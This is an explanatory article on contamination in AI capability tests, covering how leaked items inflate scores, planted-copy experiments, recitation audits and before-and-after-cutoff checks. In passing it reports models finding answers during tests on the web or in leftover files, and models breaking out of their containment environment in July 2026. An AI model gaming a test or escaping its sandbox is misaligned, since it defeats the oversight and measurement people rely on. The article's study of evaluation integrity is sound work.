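# Contamination-Proof Capability Evaluations: Testing AI Models on Material That Postdates Them

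## What is test contamination, and what does testing on later material promise?

Test contamination occurs when the questions of an AI test, their answers, or material that gives the answers away reach the model before or during the test. A contaminated score reflects both ability and exposure. Score inflation is the part of the score that the model would lose without the exposure. Machine learning has always had this problem, but it became acute with large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), because developers train them on as much of the public internet as they can collect, and most well-known tests are available there. One defense is to test a model only on material that did not exist when its developer assembled the training data or froze the finished model.

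### How developers train and test a language model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it predicts each next word fragment more accurately. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into a usable assistant by training it further on smaller and more selected material, such as example conversations, human ratings and automatically graded tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web content, datasets (some public, some private) and synthetic data that other models produced.

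Test material can enter the training data at either stage. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) that post-training datasets may resemble the tasks in a test, and that many developers keep their training data secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), a position paper, says that today's training datasets are so large that some test items almost inevitably end up in them.

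Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which its developer says no material entered its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, and warns that the models may lack information about later events. Outsiders mostly have to trust developers about these dates.

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring them. A static benchmark is fixed and usually public. Chen and colleagues write it as D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of prompts, Y the expected outputs, and S a function that compares the model's outputs with Y. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2021, is a typical static benchmark. A refreshed benchmark gains new dated items at intervals and retires old ones.

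Few people care whether a model can solve the particular tasks in HumanEval. They want to know how well it programs, and the tasks are a sample of that ability. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, restate the textbook argument for trusting such a sample: if the held-out test items and the tasks of later use are independent draws from the same distribution, the average result on the test items is an unbiased estimate of the average result in use. Exposure breaks the argument. Suppose a model solves a share p of unseen items and a larger share q of exposed items of equal difficulty, and suppose that a fraction c of the test is exposed. The expected score is then

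(1 − c)p + cq = p + c(q − p),

and the inflation is c(q − p). With p at 60%, q at 95% and c at 40%, the model scores 74%, which is 14 points too many. The formula also shows that exposure and inflation are different things. A model that gains nothing from having met an item (q = p) has a contaminated test and a correct score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine governments and the European Union work on AI testing, also warns in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data. Familiarity with a test's format can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen any of the questions.

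### The routes into the model

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, August 2026) classifies each kind of contamination by the remedy that fails against it. Earlier taxonomies were mostly useful to people building detectors. This one is more useful to test designers, who need to know which kinds of contamination a given precaution doesn't stop.

**Direct contamination** means that the training data contain the test items themselves, with their answers. Exposure counts as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, so translated, reformatted or partly paraphrased copies count too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Baidu. After solving one HumanEval problem, the model wrote out the next four problems of the test in order, with their reference solutions. One of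 them contained the original's misspelling "examble", which a model solving the problems independently would be very unlikely to reproduce.

In **derivative** contamination, the benchmark is private but its source documents are public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics test whose items were written from published case reports. Those reports are in ordinary web crawls, so a model can retrieve the association between a patient's features and a gene without having seen the test item. The test was therefore already contaminated when it was finished, and keeping it private did not help.

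**Temporal contamination** occurs when a test item treats a question as open although its answer became known before the model's training cutoff. For example, a model may be asked to predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, when its training data already contain the discovery. This can happen even if the question is new and shares no wording with anything in the training data. It is a constant risk in backtests, where a model "predicts" past events as if from an earlier date.

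Models do not always score higher on material that predates their training cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) compares how well open models of up to 70 billion parameters rank drug targets in cases from before and after each model's cutoff. Without extra documents, the models ranked targets well above chance, and their scores changed little across the cutoff. The researchers infer that the models relied on plausibility rather than memory of the trials. When the researchers supplied leaked evidence, every model's score rose. They concede that for any single case before the cutoff, nobody can tell whether a model relied on plausibility or residual memory.

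Contamination is **distributional** when new items follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues cite models that do well on freshly written word problems but often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They propose choosing a set of such harmless changes before scoring, then reporting the score with and without them.

Direct, derivative and temporal contamination inflate the score. According to Angulo and colleagues, distributional contamination changes what the score measures, so that a test of reasoning becomes a test of how well the model handles a familiar pattern. It is debatable whether this should be called contamination, since nothing that reached the model gave away the answer to any item. The practical reason to include it is that a designer who has prevented the other three kinds still has to deal with this one.

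Angulo and colleagues add a fifth route, in which the model finds answers during the test itself, on the web or in files left in the test environment. In July 2026, models even broke out of the environment meant to contain them. CAISI, the AI testing center of the US standards agency NIST, notes that models can find answers during a test even when the items postdate the model's release.

All five differ from optimizing toward a benchmark without using its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls it "benchleaking" when test items enter training and "benchmaxxing" when a developer generates similar examples, tunes the model to the answer format, or guesses what the grader rewards. Benchleaking can be detected when a model reproduces test items that were not in its input, and benchmaxxing when a model's high scores don't carry over to altered or newly written versions of the test. In practice,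 benchmaxxing is close to deliberate distributional contamination, and the boundary between the two is probably not sharp.

What later material can promise depends on the route of contamination. An item written after the cutoff cannot have been in the training data, so the direct route is closed if the dates are right, which they sometimes are not. The temporal route is closed if the outcome was still undecided at the cutoff. The derivative route is closed only if the item's sources are also new, since a new exam question may draw on a ten-year-old case report that the model has seen in training. Later material also does not remove the advantage of a familiar template, so a model tuned to olympiad problems will keep its advantage at next year's olympiad.

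### Three strengths of separation

Suppose a pool of mathematics problems appears at a steady rate from January to December of one year. A tester can separate training data from test data in three ways, listed in the table from least to most strict.

| Design | Training material | Items that count | When the model and scoring rules are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | Four fifths of the pool, January to December | The remaining fifth, January to December | At any time |
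| Time-split test | Everything up to June 30 | July to December | At any time, even after the items are public |
| Prospective test | Everything up to June 30 | October to December | September 30, before the items or their answers exist |

Machine learning students first learn to split their data at random into training and test sets. This works when future data resembles the data that was split. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting competition in which Census workers had written the training data and high-school students the official test data. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from the Census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later mixed both groups of writers across the training and test sets so that the two sets matched.

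Nobody can do that for language models, because one of the two groups does not exist yet. To measure the effect, Thomas and colleagues pretrained a small model on each year of web text and tested every model on every year. They took the prediction error on year t of a model trained on year s, and subtracted the error on year t of a model trained on year t. The difference grew steadily as the years got further apart, and it was larger when the training year came before the test year, which is how people use models.

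A random split can therefore overstate a model's performance even when no test item has leaked. *Investigation of a Data Split Strategy Involving the Time Axis* (2022) shows this for models that predict the side effects of drugs. With nine types of information about the compounds and six learning algorithms, the random split gave higher scores than the time split for six of eight side effects. The training and test compounds in the time split were chemically similar, so chemical differences between earlier and later drugs do not explain the gap.

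A time-split test counts only items dated after the model's training cutoff. This keeps out leaked items and brings the test closer to future use. Thomas and colleagues predicted each year's score for 19 open models across 12 datasets. Their average error was about a third lower when they used only the most recent earlier year than when they used the mean of all earlier years.

In the same data, however, scores also change with the date of the items for reasons unrelated to leaks. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent papers in a test of scientific citations but better on more recent articles in a test built from news. The news articles end in 2020, long before those models existed, so a training cutoff cannot explain the rise. A model may also legitimately do better on topics close to its cutoff (a recency effect), and its lower scores on later topics can look just like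 the end of contamination.

In a prospective test, evaluators freeze the model and the scoring rules before the items or their answers exist. The distinction between this and a time split comes from drug discovery, where Kearnes (2020), in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective*, called it a misunderstanding to treat the two as equivalent. A time split uses historical data, which was collected without the model's influence. Once chemists use the model to choose which compounds to make, they make different compounds, and the old held-out set represents the new data less well. Kearnes therefore reserves the word "prospective" for trials in which the model is used to make that choice.

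For language models, the more pressing worry is that people who have seen the test items can still change the model, the prompts or the scoring. Freezing all three before anyone sees the items prevents this. Doing so causes delay and costs money, and Kearnes accepts that demanding prospective validation every time would be impractical. He still considers time splits useful as a sanity check before the stricter test.

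### One olympiad, two models

The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems over nine hours, ended on March 22, according to the data-education company Enterprise DNA. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specifications list a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9. Its specifications for the successor, *Claude Fable 5.1*, list a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1.

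The olympiad problems are therefore clean by date for Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1, because problems and solutions had up to three months to circulate before Fable 5.1's cutoff. Only Anthropic could establish whether they entered its training data, so a careful tester has to treat them as exposed. Whether an item is clean depends on the model being tested, so no benchmark is permanently clean. A test that covers several models needs an eligibility rule that decides, for each model, which dated items count toward its score. A tester who wants to compare the two models on the same problems can use only problems from after June 2026.

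The olympiad is only a time-split test, even for Fable 5. Anthropic released the model eleven weeks after the contest, and the published dates don't show that the company had stopped adjusting it by March.

### What hangs on the scores

Developers and governments act on these numbers. Anthropic says in its system card that input from outside evaluators contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. From its tests, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a large increase in capabilities. Contamination can push such decisions in either direction, since it can make a model look more hazardous than it is by inflating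 its score on a test of dangerous skills, or more trustworthy than it is by inflating its score on a test of safe behavior.

Governments have begun to respond by withholding test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program, announced in July 2026, that keeps its datasets inaccessible to developers and starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. This prevents developers from training models on the test items themselves, but if the genomics items rest on published findings, models could still learn those findings from their training data.

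Readers of published scores can seldom tell which contamination routes a tester has controlled for. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. Only 5% fully described a control against direct contamination, 8% fully described one against temporal contamination, and none addressed all five routes. The two coders often disagreed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

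## How much does leaked test material raise scores?

Leaked test items inflate a model's score by c(q − p), where c is the fraction of the test that leaked, q is the model's score on leaked items, and p is its score on unseen ones. Outsiders know neither c nor p for a commercial model. Researchers who train their own models can choose c and measure q and p, and several groups have done so by adding test items to the training data a known number of times. The effects they found range from nothing measurable to nearly the whole score, depending on how many times the model was trained on each item and what kind of answer the test requires.

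### Planted multiple-choice questions

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of English web text. Both models in a pair were trained on the same web text, but one also had extra documents mixed in, including questions and answers from benchmarks such as PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene) and PIQA (physical common sense). For most of the inserted datasets, the researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 web documents that already matched the inserted material, so that these counts would be accurate.

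The random draw makes the result trustworthy. On the real web, a sentence that appears often may also be simple, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a model remembers it because it was repeated or because it is simple.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) compared the published Hubble accuracies of the contaminated model with those of its clean twin. One copy of an item raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40. The clean twin scored almost the same on each group of items, so differences in difficulty do not explain the rise. Zhang and Stadie do not mark the one-copy gain as statistically significant. However, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA rose after a single insertion in the models trained on the smaller corpus.

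These figures are values of q − p, so they apply to a whole test only if all of it leaked. If a quarter of the items had sixteen copies each in the training data and the rest had none, the test score would rise by about 5 points.

On benchmark items that Wei and colleagues had not inserted, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. They did worse on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous references. The inserted items helped only when the test presented them in a form familiar from training. When WinoGrande items appeared in training as multiple-choice questions but in the test as blanks to fill in, accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose. A model trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, could not answer the originals.

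Models transferred biographical facts better. After training on reworded biographies, they could answer new questions about the people described. This suggests that leaked source documents put a knowledge test at more risk than a reasoning test, though the researchers did not test this.

### Long answers take many more copies

On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rate the right option above a few wrong ones, but many newer tests ask for a complete solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, to the pretraining data of small models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162.

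With up to ten copies of the test problems in their training data, the models solved almost none of them, about the same as uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. The jump came entirely from recitation. No model with reported results solved more than 0.04% of the problems when only the wording or only the numbers changed.

The length of the answers partly explains the threshold. Suppose memorization has raised a model's chance of reproducing each next token to 99%. The model then reproduces a five-token answer in full 95% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it reproduces the 400-token solution 67% of the time. Memorization can therefore increase over many copies without visibly raising the score, until a small further increase raises it a lot.

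Schaeffer and colleagues saw this hidden build-up in the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. When the training data included a single copy of the test set, almost all the models reached a lower loss on the MATH solutions than the researchers estimate was possible without it, even with unlimited computing power. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates a long way from very small models. Still, the result shows that a check based on low loss can correctly detect exposure in a model whose score has not risen because of it.

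The effect of leaked test material on scores also depends on whether evaluators make a model always choose its most likely next token (temperature 0) or allow some randomness (higher temperatures). Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about two and those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. When a model is reciting a memorized solution, a single unlikely token is enough to make it deviate from that solution.

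The figure of 100 copies should not be applied to commercial models. For the largest model in the experiments, 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of all the training text, far more than an accidental leak is likely to supply. But the models tested had almost no mathematical ability. A more capable model might need to remember only part of a solution because it could work out the rest, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that their experiments cannot capture this interaction between memory and reasoning.

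### Partial leaks in forecasting

For forecasts, we can calculate how much partly remembering an outcome improves a model's score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way toward the true outcome. Write h for the honest forecast (the one the model would make without the leak), Y for the outcome, and w for the strength of the pull, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recall). The model then reports

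P = (1 − w)h + wY.

Its error is P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y). Squaring this gives a Brier loss of (1 − w)²b₀, where b₀ = (h − Y)² is the honest loss. The leak has therefore reduced the loss by

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w).

Without a leak, a model that forecasts 0.3 for an event that then happens has a loss of 0.7² = 0.49. With w = 0.5, the leak moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.65, and the loss falls to 0.35² = 0.1225. That reduction of 0.3675 is 75% of what perfect recall of the outcome would give. With w = 0.3, the reduction is still 51% of that amount.

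The law also implies that leaks inflate scores most on questions where the model's forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. If the model had forecast 0.9 without the leak, its loss would have been only 0.01, and the same half-strength leak would have reduced that loss by 0.0075, about a fiftieth as much. An average contamination rate for a whole set of forecasting questions is therefore a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

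To test this, Zhang and Stadie made two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued to train both on 95 million tokens of text. The text included invented news-style documents about real forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated how each question had turned out. The researchers removed only the outcomes from the other copy's documents, so that both copies learned the same amount about recent events. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

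On questions with no documents, the twins' Brier losses differed by only 0.003. The informed twin's advantage was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with sixteen, and 0.063 with 64, which is a quarter of the loss of a forecaster who always says 50%. The original model was uncertain on all 988 questions. By the law, a leak can improve forecasts more on such questions, so a typical question set would probably show less inflation.

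As predicted, the advantage was concentrated on hard questions. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the informed twin's probabilities had moved, then used the law to predict the advantage in each fifth. The prediction fell within the 95% interval in four of the five fifths with 16 documents and in three with 64.

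The law erred most on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much inflation. The pull there was about 0.16, compared with roughly 0.5 elsewhere. Under the formula, a pull of 0.16 removes 29% of the honest loss and a pull of 0.5 removes 75%. Leaked reports may have changed the model's answers less when they contradicted what it had otherwise learned, but this is a guess. A correction that uses one value of w for all questions will therefore deduct too much on the most surprising ones. The law also leaves out misleading leaks, such as an early news report that later proved false, and it covers only one base model and one scoring rule. It does not apply to pass-or-fail tests, where a partial memory may earn full credit or none.

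### Recited test items in released models

Evidence about released models is less direct, because nobody assigns leaks at random in commercial training. Some developers have begun to act on it anyway. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives growing contamination as a reason for abandoning that coding test.

The November 2026 paper *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which describes the Baidu model that recited HumanEval with its misspelling, has the broadest count of leaked test items. It tested four public base models (models with pretraining only) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test item as leaked if the model then wrote out that item's complete question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, none of which was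 in the input.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80% of GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) in this way. MiMo-V2.5-Base, from Xiaomi, reproduced 74% of HumanEval but little else. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 9% and 7% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, in which every leaked item counts as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo fell from 80.0 to 75.0, and the other two lost 1.5 points or less.

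The recitations are strong evidence of exposure, since a model could hardly produce hundreds of complete test items without having read them. The Anti-Hack score, however, is a poor estimate of inflation, because it amounts to setting p to zero in the formula c(q − p), as if the model could not have solved any of the leaked items by itself.

The published figures allow a milder estimate, which approximates p with the model's accuracy on the items it did not recite. That accuracy is the Anti-Hack score divided by those items' share of the test.

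| Benchmark | Share recited by ERNIE | ERNIE's reported score | Anti-Hack score | Score on items not recited | Reported scores of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 88.4 to 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86.5 | 71.7 to 85.3 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 47.5 to 50.9 |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 (six problems) | 76.4 to 98.8 |

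On GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, ERNIE answered 76% of the recited items correctly and 50% of the rest, which is in line with the other three models. Contamination therefore raised ERNIE's score by about 9 points on this benchmark, whereas the Anti-Hack score deducts 26. On GSM8K, the estimated effect is about 5 points, compared with a deduction of 74. On OpenBookQA, it is about 1 point, compared with a deduction of 84, because ERNIE could evidently answer nearly all of these questions anyway.

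The same calculation over all 20 benchmarks lowers ERNIE's average by about 1 point, while the Anti-Hack score lowers it by 16.6. The true inflation is probably somewhere between the two. One point is likely too low, because ERNIE's training data may also have included items it did not recite. On HumanEval, for example, ERNIE solved all six problems it did not recite, but it recited all the others, so those six can't be treated as a clean sample.

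MiMo reproduced almost nothing from memory on MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks, and its lead over other models was much smaller there than on HumanEval. It outscored DeepSeek's model by 5 points on MBPP and 22 on HumanEval, and Tencent's by 2 and 10. Some of the extra lead on HumanEval may reflect real differences between the two tests, but a large part of it is probably due to contamination.

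The Anti-Hack score also depends heavily on what counts as a match. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same 164 problems, but their reference solutions partly differ and HumanEval+ has stricter tests. ERNIE reproduced the wording of almost every problem in both, but it reproduced the HumanEval+ solution for only 6% of them, so its Anti-Hack score is 3.7 on HumanEval and 78.7 on HumanEval+. If reproducing the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's overall average falls to 60.9.

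The rule errs in the other direction on WinoGrande, where it overcounts leakage. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single word and have opposite answers, so a model that has just seen one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. The rule counted between 12% and 15% of the test as recited for each of the four models. The researchers say these matches are not evidence of leakage, but they deduct them anyway. More than a third of the DeepSeek and Tencent models' small losses comes from this benchmark.

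### Altered tasks and recalled rules

An evaluator can give the model new versions of the old items and see whether its score falls, instead of counting leaks. GSM1k did this in 2024 with new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Lower accuracy on the new problems was taken as a sign that a model had seen the old ones. This inference holds only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones.

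MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies the idea to programming agents. It takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs, changes their requirements or starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

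The altered tasks may simply be harder, since an extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, so these drops should not be read as inflation. Two models from different companies lost similar amounts, which fits that explanation well. The comparison lacks a control model that cannot have seen the original tasks. If such a model also dropped by 10 points, familiarity could explain only the remaining 3.3 and 5.8 points. Even that remainder would combine the effects of leaked items and of training on similar ones. The replicating team classifies the result as "benchmaxxing", optimization toward a test without its items, rather than as leakage.

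Kimi K3.1 Pro has also shown more specific signs of exposure. In Terminal-Bench, agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and tests hidden from the agent determine whether it has succeeded. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts, its output included rules found only in those hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When a task was edited to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the old one.

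In the replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the researchers instead wrote the start of each model's reasoning to prompt it to list the instructions it had received, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

Some of these could be good guesses. In one task, which asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so a model that had learned them might come close without having seen the test. Asking a model to list instructions can also lead it to invent some, which may be why even Kimi K3 produced six. An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, which adds uncertainty. The results on the edited tasks are harder to explain as guesses,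 because a model that was guessing at unstated rules should have followed the new instruction once it was stated.

None of this measures how much leaked test material raises scores. In one task, on measuring radioactivity in food, Kimi K3.1 Pro had physical reasons to make a further correction but decided that its instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the value it submitted passes the hidden test. The model may have passed only because of this recalled rule, but nobody has measured how often that happens. Comparing scores on material from before and after the training cutoff also has problems as a way to measure the inflation.

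### Why models and benchmarks differ so much

The number of copies matters mainly relative to the amount of other training text. In Hubble, the same insertions had a weaker effect on nearly every measure when the corpus grew from 100 to 500 billion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text eroded the advantage of their contaminated models. Commercial developers use far more text than either group (Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens), so a single copy of a test is less of a worry. But their models are also larger, and in Hubble the 8-billion-parameter models memorized items after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter models. Popular benchmarks also appear on the web more than once, because people repost them, translate them and discuss their answers.

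Timing can matter as much as quantity. When Wei and colleagues inserted the test items only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Inserting them only during the last quarter left a stronger memory than spreading them over the whole run. Leaks in post-training, which comes last, are therefore especially worrying. Whether further training adds to inflation can depend on how contaminated the model already is. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, lightly contaminated models got better at predicting test solutions, but those trained on more than ten copies of the test set got worse. The heavily contaminated models learned to handle new problems while forgetting the memorized ones, and in models that small the forgetting had the larger effect.

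A leak also can't raise a model's score by more than the share of questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that would solve 97% of a test unaided can gain at most 3 points, however thoroughly it has memorized the answers, while one that would solve half can gain up to 50. Contamination therefore raises scores more on hard tests than on easy ones, and more for weak models than for strong ones, which narrows the gaps a benchmark is meant to measure. ERNIE recited far more of OpenBookQA than of GPQA-Main, yet gained more on GPQA-Main, where the leaked answers turned a rough tie with its competitors into a lead of at least 8 points.

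## Can contamination be detected from scores after the fact?

Outsiders who audit a commercial model usually have little more than its answers and the developer's published training cutoff. They usually check for contamination by comparing the model's scores on items from before and after that date. Scores can change over time for legitimate reasons, and they can stay level despite a leak. Auditors therefore can't infer from a drop alone that older items leaked into training, or from level scores that the test is clean, though they tend to do so. To tell these cases apart, they need a reference from outside the test, such as a model that cannot have seen the items.

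### The before-and-after check

The check started informally in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The researcher Horace He reported that the model had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) studied this observation systematically. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a cutoff of September 2021, which divided the Codeforces problems into 6,738 older and 1,378 newer ones. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published after the cutoff.

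Newer problems might be harder, which could also explain the drop, so Roberts and colleagues counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem. They then estimated how the odds of passing a test case changed with that count, holding the problem's official difficulty constant. For Codeforces problems released before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised GPT-4's odds by 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 3.9% to 5.1%. For problems released after the cutoff, whose online copies could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the estimate was zero, give or take 1.4%.

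This is good evidence of exposure, but it is weaker for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose estimates of 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it have overlapping intervals. Roberts and colleagues also concede that some unmeasured factor could have influenced both exposure and performance. A change in odds per unit of popularity also does not measure how many points of GPT-4's score came from leaks.

The simpler version of the check, which uses only the dates, became standard. LiveCodeBench, which introduced a benchmark of dated programming-contest problems, reported clear drops in scores on problems released after the cutoff for several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

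### The same papers, with and without a drop

Who writes the questions can affect whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of these papers into 1,643 questions, each with one definite answer and more than five steps of reasoning. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). If training on the papers had helped, the models should have scored higher on the earlier ones.

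That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent, although all the models answered the same questions. There was clearly no general drop, but the researchers cannot explain the rise, though they suggest that later papers may contain more trivial results.

The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing key terms from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. Three of the models scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower on questions from after their cutoffs. Three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points on similar questions from an earlier collection of papers. A model trained on an abstract may remember the exact term that fills a blank, but the derivation needed for a multi-step problem is much harder to recall. Even the drop on the blanks may not come from memory of particular abstracts, because a model may also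 handle the vocabulary of older research better.

Rewording can have a similar effect. When o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same code still solved them, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. Results were more mixed for multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank only from 7.6 to 5.0 points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's shrank from 2.7 to 0.6 and GPT-4 went from a 1.0-point drop to a 2.8-point rise.

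To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. The method requires access to the training data, so they used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public. They picked 40 papers from that data and created one fill-in-the-blank question and one model-written question for each. For each question, they ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by estimated influence on the answer. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions (77.5%) but only 7 of the 40 model-written ones (17.5%).

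Forty papers are a small sample, but chance can hardly explain a difference that large. Part of the difference may be trivial, because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract word for word, and a training document with nearly the same text is likely to rank high for that reason alone. The ranking also doesn't measure how many points the source paper added to the model's score. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can have read the source of a question without that source having much detectable influence on its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim that a test with no drop in scores is free of contamination.

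If a score stays the same after rewording, it may be closer to the model's real ability, because the new wording may stop the model from using what it remembers, even though the model has still been exposed to the original items. Comparing scores before and after rewording can't distinguish this case from one where the leak still helps and easier reworded items hide the difference.

### Why more data does not help

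Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of extra data of the same kind can solve this problem. Let g be the time from the model's cutoff to the date on which a forecasting question resolves, so that g is negative for questions the model may have read about. Let m(g) be the model's average loss on questions at that distance. They write

m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g).

Here m₀ is the honest loss, meaning the loss the model would have with only legitimate knowledge, and L is the reduction in loss from leaks. L is zero after the cutoff, because the model cannot have read about outcomes that had not happened yet. The honest loss may vary with g in any way, since a model can legitimately know more about topics close to its cutoff. So m₀ includes both skill and this recency effect.

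After the cutoff, the auditor observes the honest loss m₀ directly. Before it, the auditor observes only m = m₀ − L, where L is the leak, and many pairs of m₀ and L give the same m. Suppose the loss cannot exceed 1, as with the Brier score. Then for any t between 0 and 1, an honest loss of m + t(1 − m) and a leak of t(1 − m) would give the observed m. The average inflation could therefore be anything from 0 to the average of 1 − m.

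Suppose a model has an average Brier loss of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. The inflation from leaks could be anywhere between 0 and 0.85, and scoring more questions would make the 0.15 more precise without narrowing that range. The top of the range is absurd because, without leaks, the model would have to be always certain and always wrong. If we assume that without leaks it would do at least as well as always forecasting 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.10. That range still includes both a clean test and one in which leaks removed 40% of the loss the model would otherwise have had.

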